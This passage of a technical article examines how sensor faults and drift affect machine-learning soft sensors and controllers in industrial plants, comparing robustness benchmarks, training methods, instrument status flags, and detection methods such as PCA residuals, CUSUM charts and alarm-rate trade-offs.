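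XGBoost's error would therefore have to rise by about 31 per cent to match that of the simple average. It rose by 0.7 per cent, about a fiftieth of that margin, while ModernTCN lost more than a quarter of its own margin. The weak starting point makes all these ratios look better, but on average XGBoost kept nearly all of its small advantage.

That average covers 33 channels, however, and would be 1.007 even if faults on one channel raised the error by 23 per cent and faults on the other 32 had no effect. The worst-case measure suggests that something like this happened. Under at least one single-channel fault, XGBoost performed no better than the simple average at a severity of 0.25, and ModernTCN did no better at 0.05. The ratio of 1.007 is thus poor evidence that soft sensors in chemical plants tolerate faults, and an engineer would learn more from the results for each channel.

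### Forecasts with several faulty channels

SensorFault-Bench, the forecasting benchmark by Windmann and colleagues, covers eight fault scenarios. Four change the values (drift, noise, spikes and shrunken fluctuations), two stretch or compress time, and two remove information (stuck sensors and gaps). Gaps affect all channels at once. The other faults spread to more channels as the severity rises, up to half of those that qualify. For each scenario p, the degradation ratio is

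D_p = mean squared error with the fault / mean squared error on clean data

The team averages over severities from 0 to 1 and reports the largest of the eight ratios.

The SensorFault-Bench ratios are not comparable with those from MuViS-C, because SensorFault-Bench uses mean squared error and MuViS-C uses RMSE. If the RMSE rises by 20 per cent, the mean squared error rises by 44 per cent, so a ratio of 1.2 in MuViS-C describes the same increase as 1.44 in SensorFault-Bench. Taking the square root of the SensorFault-Bench ratios removes this difference, but MuViS-C would still give an average over faults on one channel, while SensorFault-Bench gives the worst scenario, which usually affects several channels.

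The next table shows selected results, with squared errors on standardised data.

| Dataset | Model | Clean error | Error in worst scenario | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind turbine | ModernTCN | 0.336 | 0.397 | 1.183 |
| | GRU | 0.346 | 0.368 | 1.064 |
| | Chronos-2 | 0.401 | 0.466 | 1.160 |
| | Repeat last value | 0.389 | 0.514 | 1.320 |
| Air quality | GRU | 0.281 | 0.352 | 1.251 |
| | Chronos-2 | 0.349 | 0.429 | 1.230 |
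| | Repeat last value | 0.353 | 0.477 | 1.353 |
| Transformer | PatchTST | 0.431 | 0.566 | 1.312 |
| | DLinear | 0.438 | 0.548 | 1.251 |
| | Chronos-2 | 0.496 | 0.718 | 1.448 |
| | Repeat previous day | 0.634 | 0.817 | 1.288 |
| Road traffic | PatchTST | 0.453 | 0.759 | 1.676 |
| | ModernTCN | 0.575 | 0.728 | 1.265 |
| | Chronos-2 | 0.602 | 1.150 | 1.911 |
| | Repeat previous day | 1.270 | 1.537 | 1.210 |

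For wind turbine forecasting, ModernTCN has the lowest error on clean data. The GRU, a recurrent network similar to the LSTM, is 3 per cent worse on clean data but 7 per cent better in the worst scenario. For road traffic, PatchTST (a transformer) has by far the lowest error on clean data but does slightly worse than ModernTCN under faults.

Chronos-2 is a foundation model trained on a large collection of time series, but not on the four datasets used here. On clean air quality and wind turbine data, it was about as accurate as repeating the last value. On the transformer and road traffic data, it clearly beat that method but was also the most sensitive of all the models to faults. For traffic, its error on clean data is close to ModernTCN's, but its error in the worst scenario is more than 50% higher. These results cover only one foundation model without adaptation to the plant, and further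 training on local data might change them.

The random seed can also affect how much a model degrades. The team trained PatchTST on the air-quality data three times, changing the random seed for both training and the settings search each time. The errors on clean data were similar (0.338, 0.333 and 0.330), but the degradation ratios were 1.376, 3.460 and 1.347.

In the run that produced 3.460, the team examined 14 configurations whose error on clean validation data was within 3 per cent of the best. Their ratios ranged from 1.28 to 3.46. Spikes did the most harm to the four configurations that combined a wide network with a high learning rate. Their ratios averaged 2.39, compared with 1.33 for the other ten. As with the weights of 5 and −4, testing on clean data could not reveal the difference. Large changes in the ratio between runs were rare. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset,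 it varied by less than 0.12. Even so, a plant with several equally accurate candidates can gain a lot by testing them on faulty inputs before choosing one.

Both benchmarks had smaller predecessors. Brandt and colleagues report that in 2023 Dix and colleagues found similar sensitivity in models that classify industrial time series, and that in 2025 Windmann's team found substantial losses in forecasting. Windmann's framework divided the error on clean inputs by the error on faulty ones, as Gupta did for the fusion data, so higher scores were better. SensorFault-Bench adds a comparison of training methods, testing each against a model of the same type trained without it.

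### Three ways to train for faults

Input dropout hides whole sensors during training so that the model learns to work with those that remain. For each training example, the software picks a random set of channels to keep and sets the others to zero, which is their average after rescaling. Brandt and colleagues describe every non-empty set of channels as equally likely to be kept, so about half the sensors are missing in a typical example.

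In adversarial training, the software takes each training example and searches for the small change, at most ε for each value, that increases the model's error most. It searches in several steps, each in the direction in which the error rises fastest. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered example. In the linear model with two thermometers, the worst change shifts the estimate by ε · (|w₁| + |w₂|). This is 9ε for the weights 5 and −4 but only ε for the even weights, so adversarial training moves the model towards the even pair.

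Pretraining on simulated faults first teaches a network to reconstruct the original signal from input with stretches corrupted by zeros, biases or noise. The network is then frozen, and a small output layer on top of it learns to estimate the target quantity from clean data.

Brandt and colleagues applied all three methods to the plain transformer. The columns mean the same as in the first table, and the last column gives the degradation ratio when the system knows which channel is faulty and replaces that channel with its average.

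| Model | Clean error | Error with faults | Degradation ratio | Ratio, known fault replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untreated | 1.329 | 1.476 | 1.716 | 1.718 |
| with input dropout | 1.687 | 1.618 | 1.482 | 1.034 |
| with adversarial training | 1.764 | 1.430 | 1.253 | 1.275 |
| with pretraining | 1.601 | 1.318 | 1.272 | 1.208 |
| XGBoost, untreated | 1.449 | 1.202 | 1.281 | 1.358 |

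All three methods improved the transformer's degradation ratio but raised its error on clean data, by 20 per cent with pretraining, 27 per cent with input dropout and 33 per cent with adversarial training. Part of the improvement in the ratio therefore comes from the higher clean error in its denominator. The error on faulty inputs fell by 11 per cent with pretraining and 3 per cent with adversarial training, but rose by 10 per cent with input dropout. None of the transformers trained with these methods matched XGBoost trained without them.

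Results on single datasets varied widely. For battery charge, pretraining roughly halved the transformer's error on faulty inputs and also lowered its error on clean ones. For heart rate, it nearly doubled the error on faulty inputs, from 12.5 to 23.5 beats a minute, which is slightly worse than always predicting the average. Pretraining had an advantage in the test because it used biases and noise, which are among the benchmark's ten faults. The team also tuned the adversarial training on a few of these faults.

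When the system knew which channel was faulty, the model trained with input dropout had the best degradation ratio of all nine models, at 1.034, and the lowest absolute error on average. Its training had prepared it for the replacement of the faulty channel's input.

Input dropout reduces error when a channel fails but increases it when all channels work. With one faulty channel replaced, the heart-rate error was 15.1 beats a minute for the ordinary transformer and 13.2 for the one trained with input dropout. Without faults, the errors were 6.9 and 12.1. If a plant had to use one model all the time, the dropout-trained one would have the lower average error only if a channel were missing more than about 73 per cent of the time. For battery charge, the same calculation gives about 22 per cent. It makes more sense to use the ordinary model in normal operation and switch to the dropout-trained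 one when a channel fails.

### Smaller gains and smaller costs in forecasting

Windmann and colleagues found a much smaller trade-off. They tested seven methods on up to five types of forecasting model. For air quality, adversarial training lowered the average degradation ratio from about 1.38 to 1.25 and raised the clean squared error by only 0.004. For the wind turbine, it lowered the ratio by 0.06 and slightly reduced the clean error. The ratio did not change for the transformer data and rose by 0.02 for road traffic.

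The way settings were chosen probably explains part of the difference between the two benchmarks. Windmann and colleagues chose every method's settings by its error on clean validation data, which favours weak perturbations. Brandt and colleagues expected this problem, so they also rewarded robustness when tuning adversarial training. Their version gained more robustness but lost more accuracy.

The forecasting study also trained models on simulated faults similar but not identical to the test faults. This consistently helped with road traffic, where gaps and stuck sensors do the most harm. For air quality, it changed the ratio by −0.04, −0.22 and +0.01 in three training runs, and most of the −0.22 came from the PatchTST model that had reached 3.46. Training on one set of faults does not reliably protect a model from related ones.

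On all four datasets, averaging the forecasts of several models (an ensemble) reduced the average error both on clean inputs and in the worst scenario. The reductions were small, but no other method helped as consistently.

RevIN, which normalises each input by the statistics of its current window, raised the degradation ratio on every dataset in the benchmark, by as much as 0.27 for road traffic. It subtracts each channel's window average before the forecast and adds it back afterwards. If the tank's thermometer reads 1.2 °C too high throughout the window, the subtraction removes this bias from the input, but adding the average back returns the full 1.2 °C to the forecast of that temperature. Windmann and colleagues consider faults that alter the window statistics a possible cause of the higher ratios, but their comparisons do not isolate this cause.

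### Models and sensors that really aged

The faults in both benchmarks are simulated. Real ageing is harder to study because it requires measuring known quantities with the same sensors for years. One widely used dataset covers 36 months of such measurements. Schaller, Kruse and colleagues (2025), in *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift*, call it the only one they know of that fully represents sensor drift in practice. It contains 13,910 recordings from 16 metal-oxide gas sensors. A model has to use the sensor signals to identify which of six gases is present.

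Jourdan, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments*, trained common types of model on half of the recordings from the first ten months. They used the other half to test the models without drift and the remaining 26 months to test them with drift, and repeated the experiment ten times with different random seeds. Every model lost a great deal of accuracy as the sensors aged, including the random forest, which combines many decision trees. A single faulty channel has limited influence on a random forest, but that is little help when all 16 sensors change together.

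The models' confidence became unreliable too. A well-calibrated model is right in about 80 per cent of the cases in which its confidence is 80 per cent. All the models were well calibrated on the early recordings and much less so on later ones. The random forest's calibration worsened least, and its confidence fell along with its accuracy, so Jourdan and colleagues propose using a drop in its confidence as a signal to collect new data and retrain.

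Ageing alone does not explain these losses. Jourdan and colleagues point out that external influences also changed over the 36 months, and their experiment does not separate the two. Schaller and colleagues add that recording paused for five months so that the sensors could be deliberately contaminated. The dataset is therefore more relevant to gas detectors in plants where vapours can poison them than to a platinum thermometer in a water-filled sleeve. The data also come from a small test chamber, where the experimenters knew which gas they had injected.

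### How ordinary tests hide drift

Schaller and colleagues found that 10-fold cross-validation, a standard test, overestimates accuracy when sensors drift. The test divides the data at random into ten parts, trains a model on nine and tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served as test data. Recordings from the same month, which share the same state of ageing, therefore end up in both the training and the test sets. The paper's abstract says that the same data can appear in both sets, but cross-validation never puts a single recording in both at once.

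The bias of the tank's thermometer, for example, grows from 0 to 1.2 °C over a year. A random split puts December readings, all about 1.2 °C too high, in both the training and test sets. But when the model is in operation the following year, the bias grows from 1.2 to 2.4 °C, a range that no training example covers.

Schaller and colleagues propose two tests that keep the data in chronological order. In one, a model is trained on the earliest batches and tested on all later ones. In the other, it receives the batches one at a time and is updated along the way. They report that several published methods for drift compensation, which had done well under random splits, failed in these tests. Their own method automatically searches for a good combination of models and settings, and improved results by about 16 per cent over the alternatives. It relies on early drift showing how later drift will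 develop. This may hold for steady ageing, but not when a technician replaces a sensor or a sensor is suddenly poisoned.

A simpler approach is to retrain often. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) reports that prediction quality deteriorated rapidly without retraining in nearly all the scenarios it tested, and recommends retraining periodically, for example after every five batches of material. The study covers data drift in general, which can come from the process as well as the sensors. Retraining can compensate for a drifting input sensor if the target values come from a reliable source, such as a laboratory. It would still fail in the tank, because the control loop hides the drift.

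### When the training data contain the fault

A sensor may already be faulty when engineers collect the training data. Adams, DeCollo and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Sensor Faults on Condition Monitoring of a Hydraulic Actuator*, studied this case by corrupting only the training data and testing on clean data. Their dataset has 2,205 observations from 17 sensors, and the models had to identify the condition of four components, such as whether the pump was leaking.

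The models received the average and the variance of each signal, and a fault affects these two in different ways:

- A bias b changes the average to μ + b and leaves the variance σ² as it was.
- Noise with variance τ² leaves the average almost unchanged and raises the variance to σ² + τ².

In the experiments, sensor biases quickly harmed models that used only averages but had no effect on those that used only variances. Noise harmed the variance models almost at once, whereas the models based on averages maintained their performance until more than ten sensors were noisy. Models that received both kinds of feature degraded more slowly. A random forest also degraded less than a single decision tree.

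A fault in a single sensor, however large, made almost no difference. But this result is an average over all 17 sensors, many of which probably contribute little. When the team damaged the sensors in order from most to least important, biases quickly reduced the accuracy of the average-based models.

The study's conditions match those of a plant that replaces a faulty sensor after training. If a pressure sensor reads 5 bar too high while engineers collect the training data, a decision tree learns thresholds for that channel that are also 5 bar too high. The two errors cancel, so the model keeps its accuracy as long as the faulty sensor stays in place. Once a technician installs an accurate sensor, readings can fall on the wrong side of the thresholds. This is one more reason to record every replacement and retrain the model afterwards.

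### Controllers that learn to rely less on a sensor

A model with a low estimation error can still control a plant badly, and neither MuViS-C nor SensorFault-Bench lets a model's output affect its later inputs. An early study that included this feedback, *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Rodrigues and Azevedo, 2019), simulated a road junction with four approaches of four lanes each. A controller trained by reinforcement learning set the traffic lights from measured queue lengths, and the study examined how sensor failures and other disturbances affected it.

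The controller's inputs were designed to help with missing measurements. For lanes that share a green light, the controller receives only the longest queue. If those lanes have queues of 8, 6 and 3 cars, the input stays at 8 when the sensor for the queue of 6 fails, but drops to 6 when the sensor for the queue of 8 fails. The controller also receives the time since each direction last had a green light, which depends on no sensor and helps prevent a direction from waiting forever.

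The third measure is dropout inside the network, which randomly switches off internal units during training so that the network cannot rely on just a few of them. Input dropout removes complete sensor channels instead. Rodrigues and Azevedo call dropout a key ingredient for tolerating sensor failures, but their evidence comes from a single simulated traffic junction, where a wrong decision adds waiting time and the next green light can largely correct it.

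Brandt and colleagues cite their own 2025 study, in which pretraining on simulated faults made estimates robust enough for closed-loop autonomous driving. A vehicle usually has many sensors that respond to the same motion, so a network can reconstruct a lost signal from the others. The tank has only three readings, so a controller that relies less on its thermometer may lose information that nothing else provides.

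The proportional controller from the earlier example makes this cost visible. Let L be the product of its gain and the process gain, b the thermometer's bias, and d the temperature deviation that a disturbance would cause without control. The liquid then settles at a deviation of

x = (d − L · b) / (1 + L)

With L = 4, a thermometer bias of 1.2 °C cools the liquid by 0.96 °C, and an ordinary disturbance that would otherwise warm it by 5 °C warms it by only 1 °C. If training halves the controller's response to the thermometer, so that L = 2, the cooling from the bias falls by a sixth, to 0.80 °C, but the warming from the same disturbance rises by two thirds, to 1.67 °C.

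Adding a second thermometer is a better trade-off. If the controller keeps L = 4 and averages two thermometers, one of which reads 1.2 °C high, the liquid cools by only 0.48 °C and the controller responds to disturbances as strongly as before.

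## Telling a faulty sensor from a changed process

Averaging two thermometers halves the effect of a fault in one of them, but someone still has to find the faulty one. Suppose one thermometer in the tank reads 81.2 °C and the other 80.0 °C. The first may have drifted high or the second low, or hot feed may be flowing past the first. Sometimes an instrument detects and reports its own fault. In most other cases, engineers have to compare readings with each other or with a model of the plant.

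### What instruments report about themselves

In OPC UA, the first two bits of every status code classify the reading as good, uncertain or bad. According to the OPC Foundation's *7.38 StatusCode*, programs may use good results, uncertain ones may be unsuitable for some purposes, and bad ones are unusable. More specific codes add a reason, such as "sensor failure" or "device failure" for a bad reading, or a suspected calibration fault for an uncertain one.

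The condition of the instrument is a separate matter. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, defines status signals for it in its recommendation NE 107, which covers sensors and actuators. The OPC Foundation's *4.5.4 DeviceHealth Interface* adopts them as follows, alongside a state for normal operation:

| Status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The device or something attached to it malfunctions | Broken thermometer wire |
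| Check function | Someone is testing or configuring the device, or has entered a substitute value | Technician simulates 80 °C |
| Off-spec | The device operates outside its specified range, or its diagnostics indicate a deviation | Flow meter in a half-empty pipe |
| Maintenance required | The signal is still valid, but wear or deposits will soon limit the device | Deposits on a pH electrode |

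Wolff (2014), a manager at the instrument maker Endress+Hauser, stresses in *What does the Process Automation understand under Diagnosis?* that these categories are independent of the quality flag. A worn pH electrode can report "maintenance required" while its readings carry a good flag. Users can also reassign diagnoses to other categories or switch them off. Corrosion may count as a failure in one plant and as a maintenance request in another, so a model trained on one plant's status signals can misinterpret another's. NAMUR's *NE 107 has been revised* reports that the 2017 edition added default settings for new devices, but a plant may have changed them.

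Self-diagnosis works well for broken wires and defective electronics but usually misses drift. OPC UA has an uncertain code for reduced accuracy, but the OPC Foundation specifies it for cases where the device can determine that its accuracy has fallen. If a strained wire makes the tank's thermometer read 81.2 °C, the transmitter has no second measurement to compare this with, so the reading keeps its good flag. The same applies to a wrong density in a level transmitter. Even a value typed in by hand can count as good, under the code "local override", so a program that checks only whether a reading is good will accept it.

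### How flags get lost

Flags can also disappear between the instrument and the model. The only flag a plain 4–20 mA signal can carry is a current outside the normal range, which signals a failure. The OPC Foundation's *6.2.4.2 DataSetFieldContentMask* describes a compact message format that leaves out the flags of individual readings. If some readings in a message are bad, the sender replaces them with a default value, normally zero for a number, and marks only the whole message as uncertain. A program that ignores the message header then receives 0 °C in place of a bad tank temperature reading, with no warning.

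An average can be flagged as good even when some of the readings behind it were bad. By default, an hourly average is good only if all the data behind it were good, according to the OPC Foundation's *4.2.1 General*. Users can lower this requirement, for example to 80 per cent. Under the rules in the OPC Foundation's *5.4.3.2 StatusCode calculation*, an hour with ten bad readings out of 60 then gets a good flag, because 83 per cent of its readings were good.

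Cognite's *Status codes*, the documentation of an industrial data platform, explains that the platform treats readings without a quality flag as good and returns only good readings by default. In its example, five readings have the values 1 to 5. The first three are good, the fourth is uncertain and the fifth is bad. The average is 2.0 by default and 2.5 if the user chooses to treat uncertain readings as good. Leaving out uncertain and bad readings also creates gaps, which preprocessing software may fill with estimates. Engineers who want a model to use the flags have to request them and store them with the training data.

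### Comparing sensors that measure the same thing

The simplest check for unflagged faults is to subtract one thermometer's reading from another's and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a limit, say 0.5 °C. Many systems also require the difference to last for a minimum time, so that a single spike does not trigger the alarm. The check cannot identify which of two thermometers is faulty, but with three, software can use the median. If they read 80.0, 80.1 and 81.2 °C, the median is 80.1 °C and the thermometer reading 81.2 °C is probably faulty.

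Safety systems often use two sensors and bring the plant to a safe state when they disagree. This protects people but stops production. In *Degradation Detection in a Redundant Sensor Architecture*, Kajmakovic, Diwold and colleagues (2022) tried to predict such stops early enough for a technician to prevent them. They used public data from pH electrodes that had spent 731 days in treated urine. Six electrodes lasted long enough, which gave 15 pairs. For each pair, they calculated the daily average difference, smoothed it, and extended its trend by up to 90 days to see whether it would reach a limit. In their main example, the limit was 25 millivolts, or about 0.4 pH units.

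The forecasts were correct in 80 per cent of cases. Judging by the published error rates, a forecast of "no stop" every day would have been correct in about 83 per cent, because the difference reached the limit within 90 days in only about one case in six. The share of missed events, which is more informative, was 15 per cent in the first year, while the electrodes were under warranty, and 41 per cent over the whole period. The paper's conclusion also mentions an accuracy of up to 97 per cent, but the results reach that level only when false warnings are counted as correct. Some of those warnings were still useful, because the electrodes were drifting apart and a scheduled recalibration kept the difference from reaching the limit.

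Only three of the 15 pairs consisted of electrodes of the same type, which is the usual choice in a safety system. Identical sensors are also more likely to age alike, and the difference between their readings then doesn't show the ageing. Kajmakovic and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect identical drift, though they consider it improbable.

Comparing two thermometers can miss drift for years even if they drift at different rates. If one drifts by 1.2 °C a year and the other by 1.0 °C in the same direction, their difference grows by only 0.2 °C a year. It reaches the limit of 0.5 °C after two and a half years, when the thermometers read 3.0 and 2.5 °C too high. Adding a third thermometer may not help. If two old ones read 81.2 °C and a new one correctly reads 80.0 °C, the median is 81.2 °C and the software wrongly flags the new one as faulty.

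Plants can reduce the risk of sensors drifting together by combining different types, such as a platinum thermometer and a thermocouple, or by replacing them at different times. If two thermometers drift by 1.2 °C a year and a technician replaces one after six months, the new one's reading immediately differs from the old one's by 0.6 °C. Neither measure helps if the sensors share a clogged sample line or someone calibrated both against the same faulty reference.

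### Residuals against a model

Where a second sensor is too expensive, a model can take its place. The model predicts the sensor's reading from other channels and subtracts the prediction from the actual reading to get the residual. Noise and model errors keep the residual from being exactly zero, so engineers set a limit based on its size in normal operation.

In the heated tank, a model can predict heating power from the inflow, the feed temperature and the tank's temperature. After a year of drift hidden by the controller, the thermometer reads 80.0 °C, but the heater uses 2 per cent less power than the model predicts. Whether this residual triggers an alarm depends on how accurately the plant measures the inflow, since a 2 per cent error in the flow meter produces a residual of the same size.

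A parity check tests whether the readings satisfy an equation that should always hold, such as the mass balance used in data reconciliation. It does not require a prediction of any particular reading.

### Principal components and the squared prediction error

With hundreds of channels, writing an equation for every relationship takes too long. Principal component analysis (PCA) instead derives the relationships from past data by finding a few directions along which the readings vary together and treating the remaining variation as noise.

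Suppose the tank has three thermometers at different heights. Each reading is rescaled so that 0 means 80 °C and each unit is one standard deviation, or 0.5 °C. Because the tank is well mixed, the readings rise and fall together, and the main direction is (0.577, 0.577, 0.577). Now the first thermometer reads 1.5 °C too high, so the readings are (3, 0, 0).

1. The software multiplies each reading by the matching number in the direction and adds up the results. This gives a score of 3 × 0.577 = 1.73.
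2. It multiplies the score by the direction to reconstruct the readings, which gives (1, 1, 1).
3. It subtracts the reconstruction from the actual readings. The residuals are (2, −1, −1).
4. It adds up their squares: 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. This is the squared prediction error (SPE).

If each thermometer normally deviates from the others with a standard deviation of 0.2 on this scale, only one clean sample in a thousand has an SPE above 0.55, so 6 is clearly abnormal. If the whole tank warms by 1.5 °C instead, the readings are (3, 3, 3) and the reconstruction matches them exactly, so the SPE is zero. The score rises to 5.2, so software that also monitors the score still detects the change.

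The two healthy thermometers in the example have residuals of −1 because PCA calculates the common temperature from all three readings, including the faulty one. The fault raises the reconstructed temperature, so the correct readings seem too low. In larger models with unequal relationships, a healthy channel can have the largest residual. An operator who inspects the channel with the largest residual may therefore take apart a working instrument.

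A better way to isolate the fault is to leave out one channel at a time and estimate it from the others. When the first thermometer is left out, the remaining readings agree and the SPE falls to zero, but leaving out either the second or the third reduces it only to 4.5. If only one thermometer is faulty, this is strong evidence that it is the first.

This check still detects the fault under feedback control, but the trend display becomes misleading. If the first thermometer controls the heating, the controller cools the liquid until that thermometer reads 80 °C again. The readings become (0, −3, −3). The residuals are still (2, −1, −1) and the SPE is still 6, but the display shows a change only in the two healthy thermometers.

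### Cumulative sums for slow drift

A fixed limit treats each reading separately and ignores small deviations, even if they all point in the same direction. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds them up. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an open textbook, gives the formula for upward shifts as

C(new) = max(0, C(old) + z − k)

Here z is the deviation from the normal value in standard deviations, and k is an allowance that the software subtracts each time so that ordinary noise does not accumulate. The software raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h. A second sum detects downward shifts in the same way.

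With k = 0.5 and deviations of 1.2, 0.4, 1.5, 0.9 and 1.1, the sum goes from 0.7 to 0.6, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.6. None of these readings exceeds a limit of three standard deviations, but the sum is halfway to a threshold of 5. If the true shift is one standard deviation, each reading adds 0.5 on average, so the alarm should come after about ten readings.

*Average Run Length (ARL)*, a page by the statistics software maker SigmaXL, gives one false alarm in about 370 readings for a limit of three standard deviations. Such a limit takes about 44 readings on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. SigmaXL calculates that a cumulative sum with k = 0.5 and h = 5 detects the same shift in 10.38 readings on average, with one false alarm in about 465. Starting the sum at half the threshold shortens the delay to 6.35 readings but slightly increases false alarms. This is useful just after a recalibration,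 when a technician's mistake would be present from the first reading.

The allowance determines which shifts the sum detects best. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting it to half the size of the shift to be detected, which gives the shortest average delay for that shift at a given false-alarm rate. With a smaller allowance, the sum is better at detecting small shifts but reacts more slowly to large ones.

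In the tank, the cumulative sum should track the difference between the control thermometer and the separate one in the shutdown system. A sum of the controlled temperature would detect nothing, because the controller keeps that reading at 80 °C. If the daily average of the difference normally varies by 0.1 °C and only the control thermometer drifts, at 1.2 °C a year, the sum reaches the threshold after about a month, when the error is just 0.1 °C.

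These figures apply only if the readings are independent. Temperatures measured a minute apart are usually similar, so an ordinary slow fluctuation can push the sum over the threshold. Using daily averages reduces this problem and has little downside when the fault takes months to develop.

### Which side is wrong?

A residual shows that two sources of information disagree, but not which one is wrong. For example, three flow meters along a pipe can give two residuals, the first meter's reading minus the second's and the second's minus the third's, both in litres a minute.

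| Cause | First minus second | Second minus third |
|---|---|---|
| First meter reads 10 too high | +10 | 0 |
| Second meter reads 10 too high | −10 | +10 |
| Third meter reads 10 too high | 0 | −10 |
| Leak of 10 between first and second meter | +10 | 0 |

The pattern distinguishes faults in the three meters from one another, but a leak produces the same pattern as a fault in the first meter. No statistical method that uses only these three readings can tell the two apart, however much data it receives. Jombo and colleagues call distinguishing sensor faults from machine faults the most significant challenge in the field.

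The heated tank has the same problem, because warmer feed and thermometer drift both reduce its heating power. A thermometer in the feed pipe would show which is the cause, although it too can drift. Some evidence is available without new instruments. A jump in one channel within a second suggests an electrical fault, because a large tank of liquid can hardly change that fast. A laboratory sample can confirm that the product has changed, and someone walking along the pipe may find the leak.

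### Extra data from the device

Besides the value they measure, modern instruments record data such as the strength of their signal or the amplification it needs. Eydam, Furtner and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation between Process and Equipment Drifts in Chemical Plants*, use such data to separate equipment drift from process drift, even when both occur at once. They define equipment drift as a change in how a measuring or control device works, so the term covers actuators as well as sensors.

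The method represents each cause as an arrow showing how that cause moves the measurements away from normal. The team calculates the expected arrows from physical models, then groups real plant data into clusters and matches the clusters with the models. A data point outside all clusters probably has more than one cause, and the software breaks it down into a sum of known arrows.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that gas bubbles of a reference strength lower a liquid's measured density by 1 unit and raise the amplification by 4, while a real change in the liquid lowers the density by 2 and leaves the amplification alone. Many mixtures of the two could lower the density by 6, but only one would also raise the amplification by 8. In that mixture, the bubbles have twice their reference strength and account for 2 units of the fall in density, and the change in the liquid accounts for the other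 4. In general, separating n causes requires n measurements that respond to them in sufficiently different ways.

Eydam and colleagues applied this to a control valve in an existing chemical plant. They considered four causes: gas bubbles, solids, a real rise in density and a real fall in density. Bubbles and solids disturb the flow measurement. Density and temperature alone were not enough, so the team added the measurement gain and the signal-to-noise ratio. The data contained three clusters, which they identified as normal operation, gas bubbles and lower density. Several points outside the clusters fitted combinations of causes, such as gas bubbles with lower density.

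The team reports a high degree of certainty for these diagnoses but gives no error rate and describes no independent check, such as an inspection for bubbles. The method also requires engineers to know all possible causes in advance, and it works only for steady processes that change slowly. The team notes that most chemical plants do not meet this requirement. Ageing thermometers pose a further difficulty because a strained wire may change the resistance without affecting any other signal the transmitter records.

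### Seven hundred and twenty false alarms a day

A plant that checks 500 channels every minute makes 500 × 1,440 = 720,000 checks a day. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent then produces 720 false alarms a day, or one every two minutes. If one sensor a week really fails, operators receive about 5,000 false alarms for each real fault and will soon stop investigating the alarms.

Engineers can raise the limit or require several abnormal readings in a row, but both delay the detection of real faults. The next table compares a bias of 3.3 standard deviations, equal to the original limit, with a bias half that size. It assumes independent, normally distributed noise.

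| Alarm rule | False alarms on 500 channels | Average delay, large bias | Average delay, small bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading beyond 3.3 standard deviations | 720 a day | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
| One reading beyond 4.9 standard deviations | 5 a week | 18 minutes | 29 hours |
| Three in a row beyond 3.3 standard deviations | 1 in about 4 years | 14 minutes | 6 days |

Under either stricter rule, the small bias goes unnoticed for more than a day, so a fault that lasts only an hour would usually be missed. The last row also understates how often false alarms would occur, because in real data one abnormal reading often follows another.

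The cumulative sum also gives more false alarms when it is updated more often. At one false alarm per 465 readings, 500 channels produce about 1,550 false alarms a day if the software updates the sums every minute, but about one a day if it uses daily averages. A plant can therefore run fast checks with wide limits for sudden, large faults and slow checks with narrow limits for drift. The acceptable delay depends on how the reading is used. A delay of 29 hours may be harmless for a monthly efficiency report but far too long for the heater.

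### Learned detectors and simple rules

Many detectors now use machine learning. An autoencoder, for example, is a neural network that compresses the readings and then reconstructs them, much as PCA does, but it can also model relationships that aren't straight lines. Its reconstruction error is used like the SPE, and a fault can spread into healthy channels in the same way. The review by Jombo and colleagues lists successful applications of many such methods but does not compare them with simple rules on the same data.

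Liljenzin (2024) does make such a comparison in *Characterization & Anomaly Detection in Radio Sensors*, a master's thesis written with the telecoms company Ericsson. Liljenzin added six types of artificial fault to data from eight sensors in radio equipment and tested eight detectors, from simple statistical rules to LSTM networks. In most cases, the simple rules matched or beat the learned methods. One simple rule compares recent readings with those just before and has a built-in test for frozen values. With windows of 12 readings, it found the faulty sensor in nearly all cases of bias, spikes and stuck values, but it missed about four in five drifts. Liljenzin explains that drift looks the same as a real rise or fall without a frame of reference, and suggests that detecting it requires a comparison between sensors.

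The comparison was somewhat uneven. The successful simple rule used two windows of data, which helped it recognise a bias after the initial jump had left the newer window. One of the learned methods had only 200 training examples, to save computing time. But the networks trained on faults generated by the same formulas as the test faults, an advantage they would not have in a plant. The thesis is a reason to try simple rules first, but one study of radio equipment cannot settle the question for chemical plants.

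It also shows that a poor detector can have a high detection rate. Two of the methods, a forest of decision trees and a classical time-series model, detected faults with very high probability, but only because they classified most of the data as faulty. Their overall accuracy was about 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Even high accuracy on such a test is a poor guide to daily use, because half of the test data were faulty. Suppose a detector classifies 95 per cent of both healthy and faulty windows correctly. If only one window in 10,000 contains a fault, about one alarm in 500 is real. A fair comparison would therefore set each detector to produce the same number of false alarms a day, then measure how many faults it finds and how quickly.

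## What the system does once a fault is suspected

When a detector raises an alarm about the tank's thermometer, the heater still needs a setting for the next minute, usually before anyone knows what is wrong. The table lists the possible reactions, from least to most intervention.

| Reaction | Right when | Harmful when |
|---|---|---|
| Continue, but report a wider uncertainty | The possible error is small and the user of the estimate can allow for it | A controller acts on the estimate and ignores the uncertainty |
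| Drop or replace the channel | Engineers know which channel is faulty, and others carry the same information | The software removes the healthy channel |
| Hold the last output | The gap is short and the process settles by itself | The last output suited only a brief moment, such as full heating during start-up |
| Narrow the permitted actions | Normal operation needs only small adjustments | A real disturbance needs a large one |
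| Switch to the fallback controller | The fallback has healthy inputs | It reads the same faulty sensor |
| Hand over to the operator | The process is slow and the operator has other evidence | One network failure hands over twenty loops at once |
| Shut down safely | Nobody can tell whether the process is within its safe limits | Stopping is itself dangerous |

A system can skip steps. If the tank might be close to its 95 °C limit, the system should shut down at once. A suspected drift of 0.1 °C calls for little more than a note to the maintenance team.

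### What the reactions do to the tank

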